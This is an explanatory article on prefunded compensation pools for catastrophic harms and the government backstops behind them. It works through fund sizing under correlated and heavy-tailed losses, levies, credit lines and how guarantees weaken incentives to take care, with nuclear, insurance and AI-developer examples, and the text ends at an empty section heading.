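# Prefunded compensation pools for large-scale harms and their reliance on government backstops

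## What a prefunded pool is and who pays when it runs out

A prefunded pool is money that an industry pays in before any accident and that the law reserves for compensating victims. Wholly or partly prefunded pools cover nuclear power stations, bank deposits, oil tankers and electricity companies whose lines start wildfires, and several proposals would create one for the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A pool is usually far smaller than the worst accident its members could cause. Governments have often covered the shortfall, sometimes because a statute required it and sometimes voluntarily. A backstop is a government payment, loan or reinsurance (insurance for insurers and funds) that covers losses above what the pool can pay.

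A fund can look adequate for years just because everyone assumes the state will pay if it runs out, so judging a pool also requires judging its backstop.

### Why legislators create pools

Without a pool, the victims of an industrial accident have to sue the company that caused it, and that company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than it can pay. Liability insurance helps only while the insurer is solvent and the policy is large enough. If the insurer fails too, victims who must rely on the defendant's own money face "difficult and uncertain recovery", according to the *Issues Paper on roles and functioning of policyholder protection schemes* (2023) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for insurance regulators.

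Lawsuits are also slow. A claimant has to prove who caused the harm, what the loss is worth, and often that the company was at fault, and the company can appeal. A pool can pay on proof of loss and leave the argument about blame for later. The IAIS lists immediate availability as one advantage of collecting money in advance. It also advises governments to decide before a disaster which claims should be paid faster.

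Insurance also has limits. *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains that an insurer ordinarily gathers enough customers to predict its total losses reasonably well, then sets premiums that cover those losses and leave a profit. An industry with a handful of companies and no record of catastrophes has too few customers and losses that are too hard to predict, so insurers keep their policies small. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that the Hindustan Times ran as *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. Covering $100 billion of claims would take 2,000 such policies.

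The AI developer Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies write the risk warnings in such filings broadly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how far losses could exceed what insurers can cover. But it shows why a pool has some appeal to people who worry about AI accidents.

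### Insurance, levies and disaster relief

An insurer that cannot pay a valid claim defaults on its contract, but a pool whose statute limits payments to the money it can raise may run out of money without breaking any promise to the victims. A legislature can also make every company in an industry join a pool, whereas a company chooses its insurer and the insurer may turn it away.

Contributions to a pool may also depend little on risk. Australia's scheme for failed general insurers bases its charge on premium income, while Malaysia and Singapore charge riskier companies more. The IAIS favours some link to risk because a flat charge encourages moral hazard (taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss). But it concedes that an accurate risk scale is hard to design.

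A post-event levy, which some statutes call a retrospective premium or an assessment, is a charge on the surviving members of a pool after a loss. Companies keep their money until it is needed, and nobody has to estimate the amount in advance. There is also no large idle fund to administer or for politicians to divert to other uses. But the IAIS points out that the company that caused the loss may never pay a levy, because by then it has failed. Under prefunding, it would already have contributed along with everyone else. Many schemes combine the two, with the fund paying first and the levy held in reserve.

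The IAIS was writing about schemes that protect the customers of failed insurers. A failed insurer usually leaves substantial assets, which often cover most of the cost, but an industrial company has no comparable assets set aside for the people it might injure in an accident.

Disaster relief is different again, because nobody pays for it in advance. In *The Compensation for Victims of Disasters* (2019), Bruggeman and Faure compared four European countries and distinguished standing schemes from ad hoc relief, which victims receive only if politicians decide that their disaster deserves it. Victims of two equally damaging accidents can therefore fare very differently. Drawing on earlier economic research, they also warn that ad hoc relief can weaken the incentive to prevent losses or buy insurance. Faure's *In the aftermath of the disaster* notes that for technological accidents, the additional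 scheme usually provides extra money once liability and liability insurance run out.

### An accident with $100 billion of claims

Suppose an accident at one company causes $100 billion of valid claims. The industry's fund holds $5 billion, and a post-event levy on the surviving companies raises another $10 billion. For simplicity, assume the company at fault has no insurance. The pool pays $15 billion. The remaining $85 billion is the shortfall, meaning the part of valid claims that exceeds the fund and any levies.

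Insurers divide a loss like this into layers. A layer is a band of losses, from one amount to another, that one payer bears.

| Layer of claims | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 billion | The fund, from past contributions | $5 billion |
| $5 billion to $15 billion | The surviving companies, through the levy | $10 billion |
| $15 billion to $100 billion | Nobody yet | $85 billion |

Four parties can bear the top layer: the responsible company (C), the other companies (O), the taxpayer (T), and the victims (V), who bear it by receiving less than their losses. Once the accident has happened, C + O + T + V = $85 billion under any law, so a rule that reduces one party's share increases the share of at least one other.

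If victims can reach $20 billion of the responsible company's assets, then C is $20 billion and the other three parties share the remaining $65 billion. Bankruptcy sets that limit, but a liability cap, which is a legal limit on what the responsible company must pay for one accident, can set a lower one. If a cap limits the company's payments towards the shortfall to $2 billion, it keeps $18 billion that would otherwise have gone to victims, and the others share $83 billion.

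Supporters of a liability cap usually argue that companies would otherwise stay out of a dangerous but useful industry, while opponents usually argue that unlimited exposure keeps companies careful. American politicians and AI companies are having this dispute now. In autumn 2026, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described liability for frontier AI as unresolved. It reported that competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon and that some in government and industry opposed any liability shield for developers.

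The other companies could in principle pay everything through a second levy. If ten of them survive, each owes $8.5 billion on top of the $1 billion it has already paid. Whether they can find the money depends on what caused the accident. The IAIS warns that when a systemic problem causes a loss, the companies that owe the levy may themselves be weakened. Losses that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated losses. If an accident exposed a flaw common to a whole technology, regulators might halt it everywhere, and the industry's income would then collapse in the year of the levy. Some laws cap the levy for this sort of reason. Australia's cap is 5% of each general insurer's gross premiums. Companies can also pass a levy on through higher prices, so their customers may bear part of O.

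If nobody else pays, the victims bear the remaining $85 billion. With equal treatment, each receives 15 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $200,000 loss gets $30,000. A legislature might prefer to rank the claims. If $10 billion of them are for injuries and $90 billion for property, paying the injured in full leaves $5 billion for property owners, or less than 6 cents on the dollar. Ranking changes how the money is divided among victims, but their total uncompensated loss, V, is still $85 billion.

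Victims bear any shortfall by default, because the other three parties pay only when a law, a court or a vote requires them to.

### Loans, grants and guarantees

The taxpayer's share depends on whether the government gives the pool a grant or a loan. A grant of $85 billion makes T equal to $85 billion. An $85 billion loan pays victims just as quickly, but if the industry repays it through later levies, the cost counts toward O instead. The IAIS describes arrangements in which a government lends to a scheme after a failure and recovers the money through levies on premiums.

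Taxpayers may not get back what the government lends a pool. Repayment requires an industry large enough to carry the debt. At 4% interest, an $85 billion loan accrues $3.4 billion in interest in the first year. An industry that could pay $10 billion a year would repay it in the eleventh year, but one that could pay only $3 billion a year would owe more each year, and the loan would effectively be a grant. Legislatures can also cancel the debt outright. GAO recorded that the US fund that insures credit-union deposits repaid what it had borrowed from the Treasury during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, but that Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood insurance programme's debt in 2017.

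A second distinction concerns what the government promised before the accident. *Contingent Government Liabilities*, by the World Bank economist Hana Polackova (1998), gives the standard account. A law or contract creates an explicit liability, while an implicit one rests on public expectations, political pressure and the role that society assigns to the state. Either kind can be contingent, meaning it falls due only if some event occurs. For a pool, an explicit guarantee is a backstop whose terms are set out in a law or contract. An implicit guarantee is the expectation that a government will pay although no law obliges it to.

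One accident can involve both explicit and implicit guarantees. Suppose the law commits the government to pay claims between $15 billion and $60 billion. The explicit guarantee then supplies $45 billion, leaving $40 billion of claims that an implicit guarantee might cover. GAO finds this combination in the federal corporation that insures private pensions. The corporation's own obligations, up to a statutory limit, are explicit exposures. Losses beyond its resources are an implicit exposure to the extent that people expect the government to cover them.

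Some government promises give victims much more than a hope of payment but somewhat less than a debt they can collect. For example, US law provides for the federal government to cover damage from a commercial space launch above the launch company's own insurance, up to about $3.1 billion per launch in 2017. The statute sets the terms, but Congress would first have to appropriate the money, so GAO classes the exposure as implicit.

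Implicit guarantees are hard to measure because, as Polackova explains, the triggering event is uncertain, the sum at stake is difficult to value, and nobody can predict how far the government will go. In the invented accident, T could be anything from zero to $85 billion. Past government aid strengthens the expectation of more. According to GAO, Congress voted extra money for major disasters in 9 of the 14 fiscal years from 2005 to 2018, for a total of $138 billion. Regulation may also strengthen the expectation. The IMF's *How to Strengthen the Management of Government Guarantees* gives the example of tighter controls on local government borrowing, which might lead people to believe that the central government backs the debt. It seems plausible that a pool which the state designs and supervises would have a similar effect, though the IMF's example is quite different from an accident fund.

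Given that expectation, a government might do better to make the guarantee explicit. The OECD argues for this where an implicit guarantee already exists and the government cannot withdraw it. The government can set an outer limit on an explicit guarantee and charge the industry a premium for it, whereas the industry pays nothing for an implicit one. If the invented accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, covering its $85 billion shortfall would cost taxpayers an average of $85 million a year, and the government could charge the industry at least that much.

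The outer limit is the weak point. Polackova also wants governments to announce in advance where their help will stop, yet she observes that in financial crises they end up paying far more than the law requires. A $60 billion limit holds only if ministers are willing to leave $40 billion of valid claims unpaid. It is also tempting for a legislature to offer a generous guarantee because, as the IMF notes, issuing one takes no cash from the budget at the time.

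### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Probability models can estimate how large a fund must be to have a chosen probability of paying its claims, given believable figures for rare, very large losses. Economic theory can identify when a guarantee makes companies less careful, but it is less useful for estimating the size of that effect.

The histories of individual funds show what governments did when the money ran out and whether the industry paid them back, but there are few such cases and each has its own circumstances. Statistical studies cover more cases in less detail. Researchers writing for the World Economic Forum (2016) collected more than 200 episodes in 80 countries, between 1990 and 2014, in which contingent liabilities fell due. A collection of that size can show how often governments end up paying and how much, although it mixes accident funds with quite different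 obligations, such as loan guarantees.

The evidence for AI consists of loss scenarios and insurance-market data, which can indicate how far possible claims exceed the cover insurers sell. Past incidents are less useful. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and found that misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. These cases offer little guidance on an accident with $100 billion of claims, so estimates for the top layer have to come from scenarios.

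## How large a fund has to be

No fund can be large enough for every conceivable accident, so choosing its size also means choosing how often it may fail. Actuaries express that choice as a probability. A fund has capital adequacy if it holds enough to pay all valid claims with a chosen probability over a chosen period, for instance in 99.5% of years. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, took the 99.5% figure from the European Union's draft Solvency II rules, which require an insurer to keep its yearly chance of insolvency below 0.5%.

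The value at risk is the smallest amount of money that meets the target. If the 99.5% value at risk is $19 billion, losses stay at or below $19 billion in 99.5% of years. The value at risk would be the same whether losses in the other years averaged $20 billion or $2 trillion. Expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, does reflect the difference. Despite its name, it counts the whole loss, including the part that the fund can pay.

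The choice of risk measure affects how insurers behave. Kousky and Cooke point out that an insurer managing only to value at risk has no reason to care how far a loss exceeds it, and the public effectively bears the excess.

### Losses that share a cause

If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 billion loss, an average of ten firms have a loss each year, and expected annual losses are $10 billion. The standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about three firms. A fund of $19 billion is enough in 99.5% of years. Losses in the worst 0.5% of years average about $20 billion (the expected shortfall), so even in those years the fund usually falls only slightly short.

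A pool of ten such firms has expected losses of $100 million, but it needs $1 billion to meet the same target. Each firm has to contribute $100 million, compared with $19 million in the larger pool. Jaffee (2006), in *Commentary*, cites the economist David Cummins for the general result that, if losses are independent, the capital needed per policy beyond expected losses shrinks towards zero as the number of policies grows. An industry with only a few companies gets little of this benefit.

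Now suppose that all 1,000 firms share a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance each year of causing every firm's loss at once. Expected losses are still $10 billion, but a fund that meets the 99.5% target needs $1,000 billion. A probability target is of little use for sizing a pool like this one. If the legislature relaxed the target to 99%, the required fund would be zero, because no losses occur in 99% of years.

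Most real pools lie between these extremes. If N members each have losses with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(N + N(N−1)ρ). This grows with the square root of N when ρ is zero, but for any positive ρ it becomes nearly proportional to N as the pool grows, and adding members then barely reduces the standard deviation per member.

Kousky and Cooke calculate this for an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. To meet the 99.5% target, the insurer needs 1.26 times its expected losses if losses are independent, and 9.1 times if every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1. (They assume that total losses follow a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation when losses are correlated.) In their example, a homeowner with $20,000 of wealth would pay at most about twice the expected loss, so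 nobody would buy the correlated policies. A legislature can compel companies to join a pool at that price, but someone still has to supply the money.

The small correlations that do this damage are hard to detect. When Kousky and Cooke compared flood insurance claims in random pairs of US counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and a standard test could not distinguish the correlation from zero in 91% of the pairs. When they compared the total claims of random groups of 500 counties, the average correlation between groups was 0.71. A regulator who checked companies two at a time might therefore conclude that their risks were unrelated and seriously misjudge the risk to the pool.

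Losses can also be weakly correlated in ordinary years and strongly correlated in terrible ones, a pattern statisticians call tail dependence. In Florida, rivers usually rise without damaging wind, and many windstorms bring too little rain to flood anything, but a severe hurricane causes both wind damage and flooding. Kousky and Cooke found that the largest wind and flood payments there tended to fall in the same counties and months, a link that data from quiet years would not have shown.

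For AI, the obvious shared cause is the underlying model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect a large part of the market. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Losses with a heavy tail

The firms above could lose only $1 billion each. Many kinds of accident have no such limit, and they follow a heavy tail, a pattern in which rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. For losses L of at least $1 billion, measured in billions, the chance that an accident costs more than x is

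P(L > x) = (1/x)^a.

The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. A $100 billion accident, like the one in the earlier example, is a one-in-10,000 event if a = 2 and about a one-in-250 event if a = 1.2.

When a is above 1, the average accident costs a/(a−1) billion dollars. The average amount by which accidents exceed a fund of F billion, counting zero when the fund is sufficient, is F^(1−a)/(a−1). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of expected losses that lies above the fund:

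(1/a) × (1/F)^(a−1).

With a = 1.2, a $15 billion fund pays in full for 96% of accidents but leaves about 48% of expected losses uncovered. With a = 2, it leaves about 3% uncovered.

| Tail index a | Accidents that a $15 billion fund covers in full | Expected losses above the $15 billion fund | Fund needed to cover 99.5% of accidents | Average cost of the worst 0.5% of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
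| 2 | 99.6% | 3% | $14 billion | $28 billion |
| 1.5 | 98.3% | 17% | $34 billion | $103 billion |
| 1.2 | 96.1% | 48% | $83 billion | $496 billion |
| 1 | 93.3% | No finite figure | $200 billion | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 85.0% | No finite figure | $1,937 billion | Infinite |

A bigger fund helps little when the tail is heavy. With a = 1.2, doubling the fund to $30 billion lowers the share of expected losses above it from 48% to 42%. Lowering that share to 10% would take a fund of about $40 trillion.

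The mean becomes infinite when a is 1 or less because large losses do not become rare fast enough. Accidents can be grouped by loss into bands of $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on without end. With a = 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the band below it, so the total approaches a finite limit. With a = 1, an accident ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. With a = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below it.

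Real losses are finite because there is only so much to destroy. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but defend the models because they often fit the data better, and because putting a ceiling on losses can give unstable or misleading answers. With a = 0.7 and a ceiling of $1 trillion, the average accident costs $24 billion. With a ceiling of $10 trillion, the average doubles to about $50 billion. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on a guess about the worst case.

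Several risks that matter for compensation pools seem to be in this range. Chen and Wang collect tail index estimates from earlier research: 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. The standard method uses only the largest observations, typically the top 1% to 5%, and an industry with 20 recorded accidents has at most one observation in that group. The method can fail even with plentiful data. Kousky and Cooke applied it to US property damage from natural disasters between 1960 and 2007 and could not tell whether the index was above or below 1. They also found that disaster deaths had a very heavy tail when counted per county but not per resident, because the extreme counts came from disasters that struck populous places. A heavy tail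 may therefore reflect how many people are exposed to one hazard, which a regulator can sometimes change.

Jaffee is less worried about limited data, and notes that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch, with no loss history. But a satellite insurer knows the most it can lose, whereas a catastrophe pool usually does not.

#### When sharing makes things worse

Heavy tails also undermine the basic reason for pooling. Jaffee describes an insurer that swaps half of one catastrophic risk for half of another and ends up more exposed. If n companies each face one independent Pareto loss with tail index a and split the total equally, the chance that a company's bill exceeds a given large sum changes by a factor of about n^(1−a). With ten companies and a = 2, the chance falls by 90%. With a = 0.7, it doubles, because each company now also bears a tenth of each of the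 other nine companies' losses, and a tenth of a sufficiently large loss is still ruinous. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) extends the point to any sensible attitude to risk and concludes that such companies would not choose to share losses.

That is an argument against voluntary pools more than against compulsory ones. The model assumes that companies pay whatever they owe, but a company that goes bankrupt leaves its victims to bear the unpaid losses. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, allows for limited liability. It shows that insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully, because sharing works only if enough insurers take part. A central agency might then help coordinate them.

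### What the yearly target hides

The table measures success per accident, but regulators set targets per year, and a yearly target is much easier to meet if accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one accident every 50 years on average, with a = 1.2. The yearly chance of an accident is 2%, so the fund can fail in a quarter of accidents and still meet the 99.5% target. A fund of about $3.2 billion is enough to do this, but it leaves two-thirds of expected losses uncovered.

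This fund is adequate by the standard of European insurance law. For victims, a better test is the share of expected losses that the fund can pay, or the chance that it can pay in full if an accident happens.

### Why funds stay small

The standard explanation of why private insurers struggle to cover catastrophes comes from Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (published in the Journal of Risk and Insurance in 1997). They argue that the main obstacle is arranging enough capital to settle a large loss, and that textbook problems such as moral hazard matter less.

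A fund collects premiums gradually but may have to cover a catastrophic loss all at once. A $10 billion accident with a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $100 million a year. A fund that collects exactly that amount and earns no interest takes a century to reach $10 billion, and there is a 63% chance that the accident happens first. Someone therefore has to supply the shortfall from the start or lend it after the accident.

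In principle an insurer could hold the billions itself. Jaffee and Russell give four reasons why American insurers did not:

- Accounting rules did not let insurers set up reserves for losses that had not yet happened.
- The tax system gave them no incentive to build such reserves.
- A company with a large pile of cash was an attractive takeover target, and managers feared losing control.
- Regulators were reluctant to approve higher premiums for a company that already looked rich.

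Kousky and Cooke repeat an example of how tax reduces an insurer's savings. An insurer collects $1,000 a year against a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 loss. After tax at 35%, it keeps $650 of each year's premium. If the loss comes in the tenth year, the insurer has saved $5,850 from the first nine years instead of $9,000. It can recover some of the tax later, but it needs the cash when the loss occurs.

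Jaffee later added that an executive who bankrupts an insurer by covering a catastrophe loses his job and reputation, even if the bet was a good one for well-diversified shareholders. In 2005 the president of the insurer Allstate said publicly that rare, very expensive events were a matter for the federal government. Jaffee observes that the insurers that do cover such events, such as Warren Buffett's companies and Lloyd's of London, have ownership structures that avoid this conflict between managers and shareholders.

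A statutory pool avoids most of these obstacles. The law can reserve its money for victims and exempt it from tax, and nobody can take the pool over. Jaffee and Russell saw these advantages in the public schemes of California, Florida and Hawaii, and argued that private insurers would probably return if they had them too. Their explanation therefore accounts for the lack of private insurance that pools make up for, but not for the small size of the pools.

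The cost of idle capital partly explains this. Suppose the companies in a pool could earn 10% by investing in their own businesses, while the fund earns 4% on government bonds. A $15 billion fund then costs them $900 million a year in forgone returns. If accidents happen once in 50 years and a = 1.2, expected losses are only $120 million a year. The $900 million figure somewhat overstates the true cost, because bonds are safer than the businesses, but members will make the comparison when they lobby against higher contributions.

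Reinsurance is also expensive. *The Limited Financing of Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1997) found that insurers reinsured only a small fraction of their catastrophe exposure, although many lacked the capital to survive a medium or large disaster. *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks* (Froot and O'Connell) found that US catastrophe reinsurance prices from 1970 to 1994 were generally above fair value, particularly after large events, and that reinsurers' high cost of capital seemed to be an important reason. A pool that relied on reinsurance would face the highest prices just after an accident had emptied its fund.

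A large balance that sits untouched for decades is also politically vulnerable. It may tempt a finance minister to spend it, and members can argue persuasively for a pause in contributions because nothing has gone wrong. But 20 years without an accident are weak evidence that the industry is safe, since even with a 2% chance of an accident each year, the probability of such a run is 67%.

Unlike any insurer, a government can borrow quickly after an accident and repay the debt from taxes over decades, so it need not hold the money beforehand. Kousky and Cooke list this ability to spread losses over time as an argument for leaving the most extreme losses to government. The advantage is real, but lenders offer the state good terms partly because taxpayers back the debt, and they charge nothing for that backing.

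### Paying in advance, by levy or on credit

A pool can raise money before an accident, charge a levy after it, or draw on a credit line, which is a lender's advance promise to lend up to a stated amount. These methods differ in how fast victims receive money and who ends up paying.

| Source of money | Speed | Who finally pays | Can they still pay after the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | At once, up to its balance | All members, including the one that caused the accident | They already have |
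| Post-event levy | After billing and collection | Surviving members and their customers | Probably, unless a shared cause has weakened them |
| Credit line | Within days, if the lender keeps its promise | Surviving members, through later levies | They have longer to pay, but need an income for years |

Levies are most dependable in pools whose losses are independent, though those pools seldom need them. In the example of the 1,000 firms, if 25 independent losses occur in one year, a $19 billion fund is $6 billion short, and the 975 unaffected firms can cover the gap for about $6 million each. If the shared flaw causes a loss at every firm, the fund is $981 billion short and there are no unaffected firms to cover the gap.

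Jaffee wrote in 2006 that, after several bad hurricane seasons, Florida's public hurricane plans were surviving only because they had high deductibles and could add levies to later premiums. They could raise this money because homeowners still had houses to insure and mortgage lenders required wind cover. An industry halted after an accident would have no such customers to charge.

A credit line adds the risk that the lender is itself in trouble. Catastrophe bonds remove that risk in theory, because investors hand over the money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens, but the bonds still depend on whoever holds the money and guarantees its return. Kousky and Cooke note that one such bond missed an interest payment when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, although no natural disaster was involved.

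### The case for a small fund with a credit line

There is a good argument for keeping the fund small and borrowing the rest. With the 6% gap in returns assumed above, each dollar in the fund costs its owners 6 cents a year, whether or not it is needed. The first dollar pays out whenever there is an accident, which is in 2% of years, so holding it costs $3 for every dollar of claims it pays. The last dollar of a $15 billion fund is needed only if an accident exceeds $15 billion. With a = 1.2, that happens in fewer than one year in a thousand, so holding that dollar costs about $77 for every dollar of claims it pays.

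A lender that charged a standby fee of 0.1% a year would supply that last dollar for about $1.30 per dollar of claims, plus interest and repayment. An efficient pool therefore keeps enough cash to pay claims from small accidents in full and to make the first payments after a large one, and arranges credit for the rest, rather than holding $83 billion in bonds to cover 99.5% of accidents.

The argument assumes a standby fee that reflects risk, but governments often don't charge one for credit. Jaffee notes that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which the US Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, provided reinsurance without charge. California committed no state money to its earthquake pool, but he guessed that the state would pay if necessary. If he was right, the pool had a credit line with no fee and no stated limit. Where a fee exists, it may have little to do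 with risk. According to Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, American nuclear operators paid an indemnity fee equal to a plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier.

If the government charges nothing for its credit line, comparing the line's cost with a fund's is meaningless, because any fund will look wasteful. The pool's members will want the smallest fund and the largest credit line they can get.

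Setting a fair price is difficult, however. If a government line covers claims between $15 billion and $100 billion in an industry that has one accident every 50 years and never repays, the expected cost to taxpayers is about $1 million a year if a = 2, $18 million if a = 1.2, and $115 million if a = 0.7. The available data may not show which value of a is right. Repayment would lower all three figures, but it would recover the least after accidents that destroy the industry's income.

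Still, even the highest of them is affordable for an industry capable of causing $100 billion of damage, so a government unsure how heavy the tail is could charge for the heavier one. Jaffee's rule is that government schemes should copy a working private market, with premiums that reflect each participant's risk and no subsidies. By that standard $115 million would be too low, because a private reinsurer would also want a return on the capital it put at risk.

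## How a guarantee changes the care people take

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of an accident. A company can usually lower that chance by spending on safety, and how much it spends depends partly on what it would have to pay after an accident. A fund or guarantee that pays in the company's place may therefore make an accident more likely.

### What a company with limited assets will spend

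The standard analysis of judgment-proof companies comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be a company's yearly spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident would cause. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) × L.

A company whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y. If it simply wants the lowest average cost, it chooses the care that minimises

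x + p(x) × y.

A liability cap below y replaces y in this formula, so it can make a rich company behave like a poor one.

Suppose the $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety programme costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The programme lowers expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so it is worth two and a half times what it costs. But if a company is liable for at most $15 billion, its own expected payments fall only from $150 million to $75 million a year. It would spend $200 million to save $75 million, so it does not buy the programme.

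The programme would pay for itself only if the company had at least $40 billion at stake. Raising the company's liability from $15 billion to $35 billion would provide more money for victims but would not change its decision about the programme.

The company has even less reason to take precautions that limit the damage. A containment system that cut the cost of the accident from $100 billion to $50 billion would save it nothing, because the company would pay $15 billion either way.

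Limited assets also distort the decision whether to operate. Even with the programme, the risk costs society $700 million a year: $200 million for the programme and $500 million of remaining expected harm. A plant that earns $400 million a year should therefore close. But the company expects to pay only $150 million itself, so it keeps the plant open.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a company that buys the programme owes nothing. The programme then saves it the whole $150 million instead of half. That is still too little to make the programme worth buying, but it would now be worthwhile for a company with $20 billion at stake. Shavell finds that negligence generally gives judgment-proof companies stronger incentives to take care. A pool that pays victims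 regardless of fault can keep some of this advantage by recovering money from careless companies.

One complication is that limited assets make care slightly cheaper, because victims cannot later claim money already spent on safety. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) argues that this can lead to excessive care only where care lowers the chance of an accident, not where it lowers only the harm. For rare accidents the effect is tiny, worth about $1 million a year in the example.

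More importantly, owners may lose their future profits as well as their present assets. If those profits are worth $30 billion, the owners have $45 billion at stake and buy the programme. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this concern for survival can either increase or reduce care. A company that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident may see safety spending as the greater danger, and take even less care than the simple formula predicts.

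### What a premium does

Insurance could put the full $100 billion at stake, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover, because 85% of the premium would pay for losses that the company would otherwise leave to others. Legislatures therefore often make insurance compulsory.

Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can improve care or eliminate it. A fully insured company takes the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe its care and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, it takes none, which is worse than having no insurance, since an uninsured company at least has its own assets to protect. The table applies this to the safety programme, assuming the company can afford the premium and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss when the company takes no extra care.

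| Arrangement | Company's yearly cost without the programme | Yearly cost with it | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm, with enough assets to pay | $1,000 million | $700 million | Yes |
| Liable up to $15 billion, uninsured | $150 million | $275 million | No |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | No |
| Fully insured, premium reflects half of the reduction in risk | $1,000 million | $950 million | Yes |
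| Fully insured, premium reflects all of it | $1,000 million | $700 million | Yes |

The insurer does not need to measure risk precisely. Any discount over $200 million is enough, which is 40% of the true reduction in expected harm. Trout makes the related point that a premium can be too high or too low overall and still encourage care, as long as it adjusts properly when care changes.

But the insurer has to detect the change, and accident records are too sparse to reveal it. A plant with a 1% yearly risk of an accident has a 37% chance of going a century without one, compared with 61% for a plant with half that risk. The insurer therefore has to inspect plants and model their risk instead.

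Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, American nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time gave a figure of one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate covered the whole industry, though, and it is harder to estimate how much one operator's training programme lowers the risk at one plant.

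A crude premium still has some use if it rises with output or the number of plants, because it gives companies a reason to do less of the dangerous activity, even if not to do it more carefully. The American nuclear fees based on a plant's maximum power were of this kind, and Trout observes that they could affect care only through the size of the plant an operator chose to design.

### Deductibles, inspections and rules

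An insurer that cannot observe how much care a company takes may require a deductible, so that the company pays the first part of any loss. In the example, the deductible would have to be $40 billion to make the programme worthwhile, but the company has only $15 billion. Deductibles work for losses that a company can pay, but pools exist to cover larger ones.

A co-payment, a fixed share of every claim, is subject to the same limit but gives the company a reason to contain the damage. With a $15 billion deductible, the company pays the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $100 billion one. With a 10% co-payment, it pays $2 billion for the smaller accident and $10 billion for the larger. But the co-payment gives the company less incentive to prevent the $100 billion accident, because the programme saves the company $50 million a year instead of $75 million.

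Experience rating, which raises a company's premium after it makes claims, suits risks like car accidents. For an accident that happens once a century, the increase comes too late, and the company may not survive to pay it. An insurer could base the premium on near misses, which are much more common, but companies would then save money by not reporting them.

The other members of a pool have a reason to watch a careless company because they pay the levy. Suppose ten of them would each owe $1 billion after an accident. The programme saves each of them $5 million a year on average, or $50 million together. It also saves the company itself $75 million, so the industry spends $200 million to save $125 million. All eleven companies would vote against making the programme compulsory, because each would spend $200 million to save $125 million. Members may monitor one another to protect the pool's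 money, but they have no financial reason to prevent losses that the state or the victims will bear.

The vote would change if one company's accident damaged the whole industry. If regulators halted every plant and the other ten companies each lost $5 billion of profits, they would have another $50 billion at stake, and the programme would be worth a further $250 million a year to them. Something like this seems to have happened in American nuclear power. By Trout's account, operators had been liable for levies after one another's accidents since 1975, but they began to police themselves effectively only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that one operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute to inspect plants, and an industry mutual that insures only the institute's members and considers its inspections when setting premiums.

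A regulator can also order the company to run the programme. This works even if the company has few assets, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile. A company that obeys the rule still does not pay for the remaining $500 million of expected harm, so it may keep operating a plant that should close.

Another possibility is to admit only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out companies whose activity is worthwhile. For example, a company might easily afford the $1 billion a year that its accidents cost on average but have less than the required $40 billion in assets. None of these remedies is good enough alone, and Shavell suggested in 1986 that a combination would probably work best.

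### The guarantee as an option

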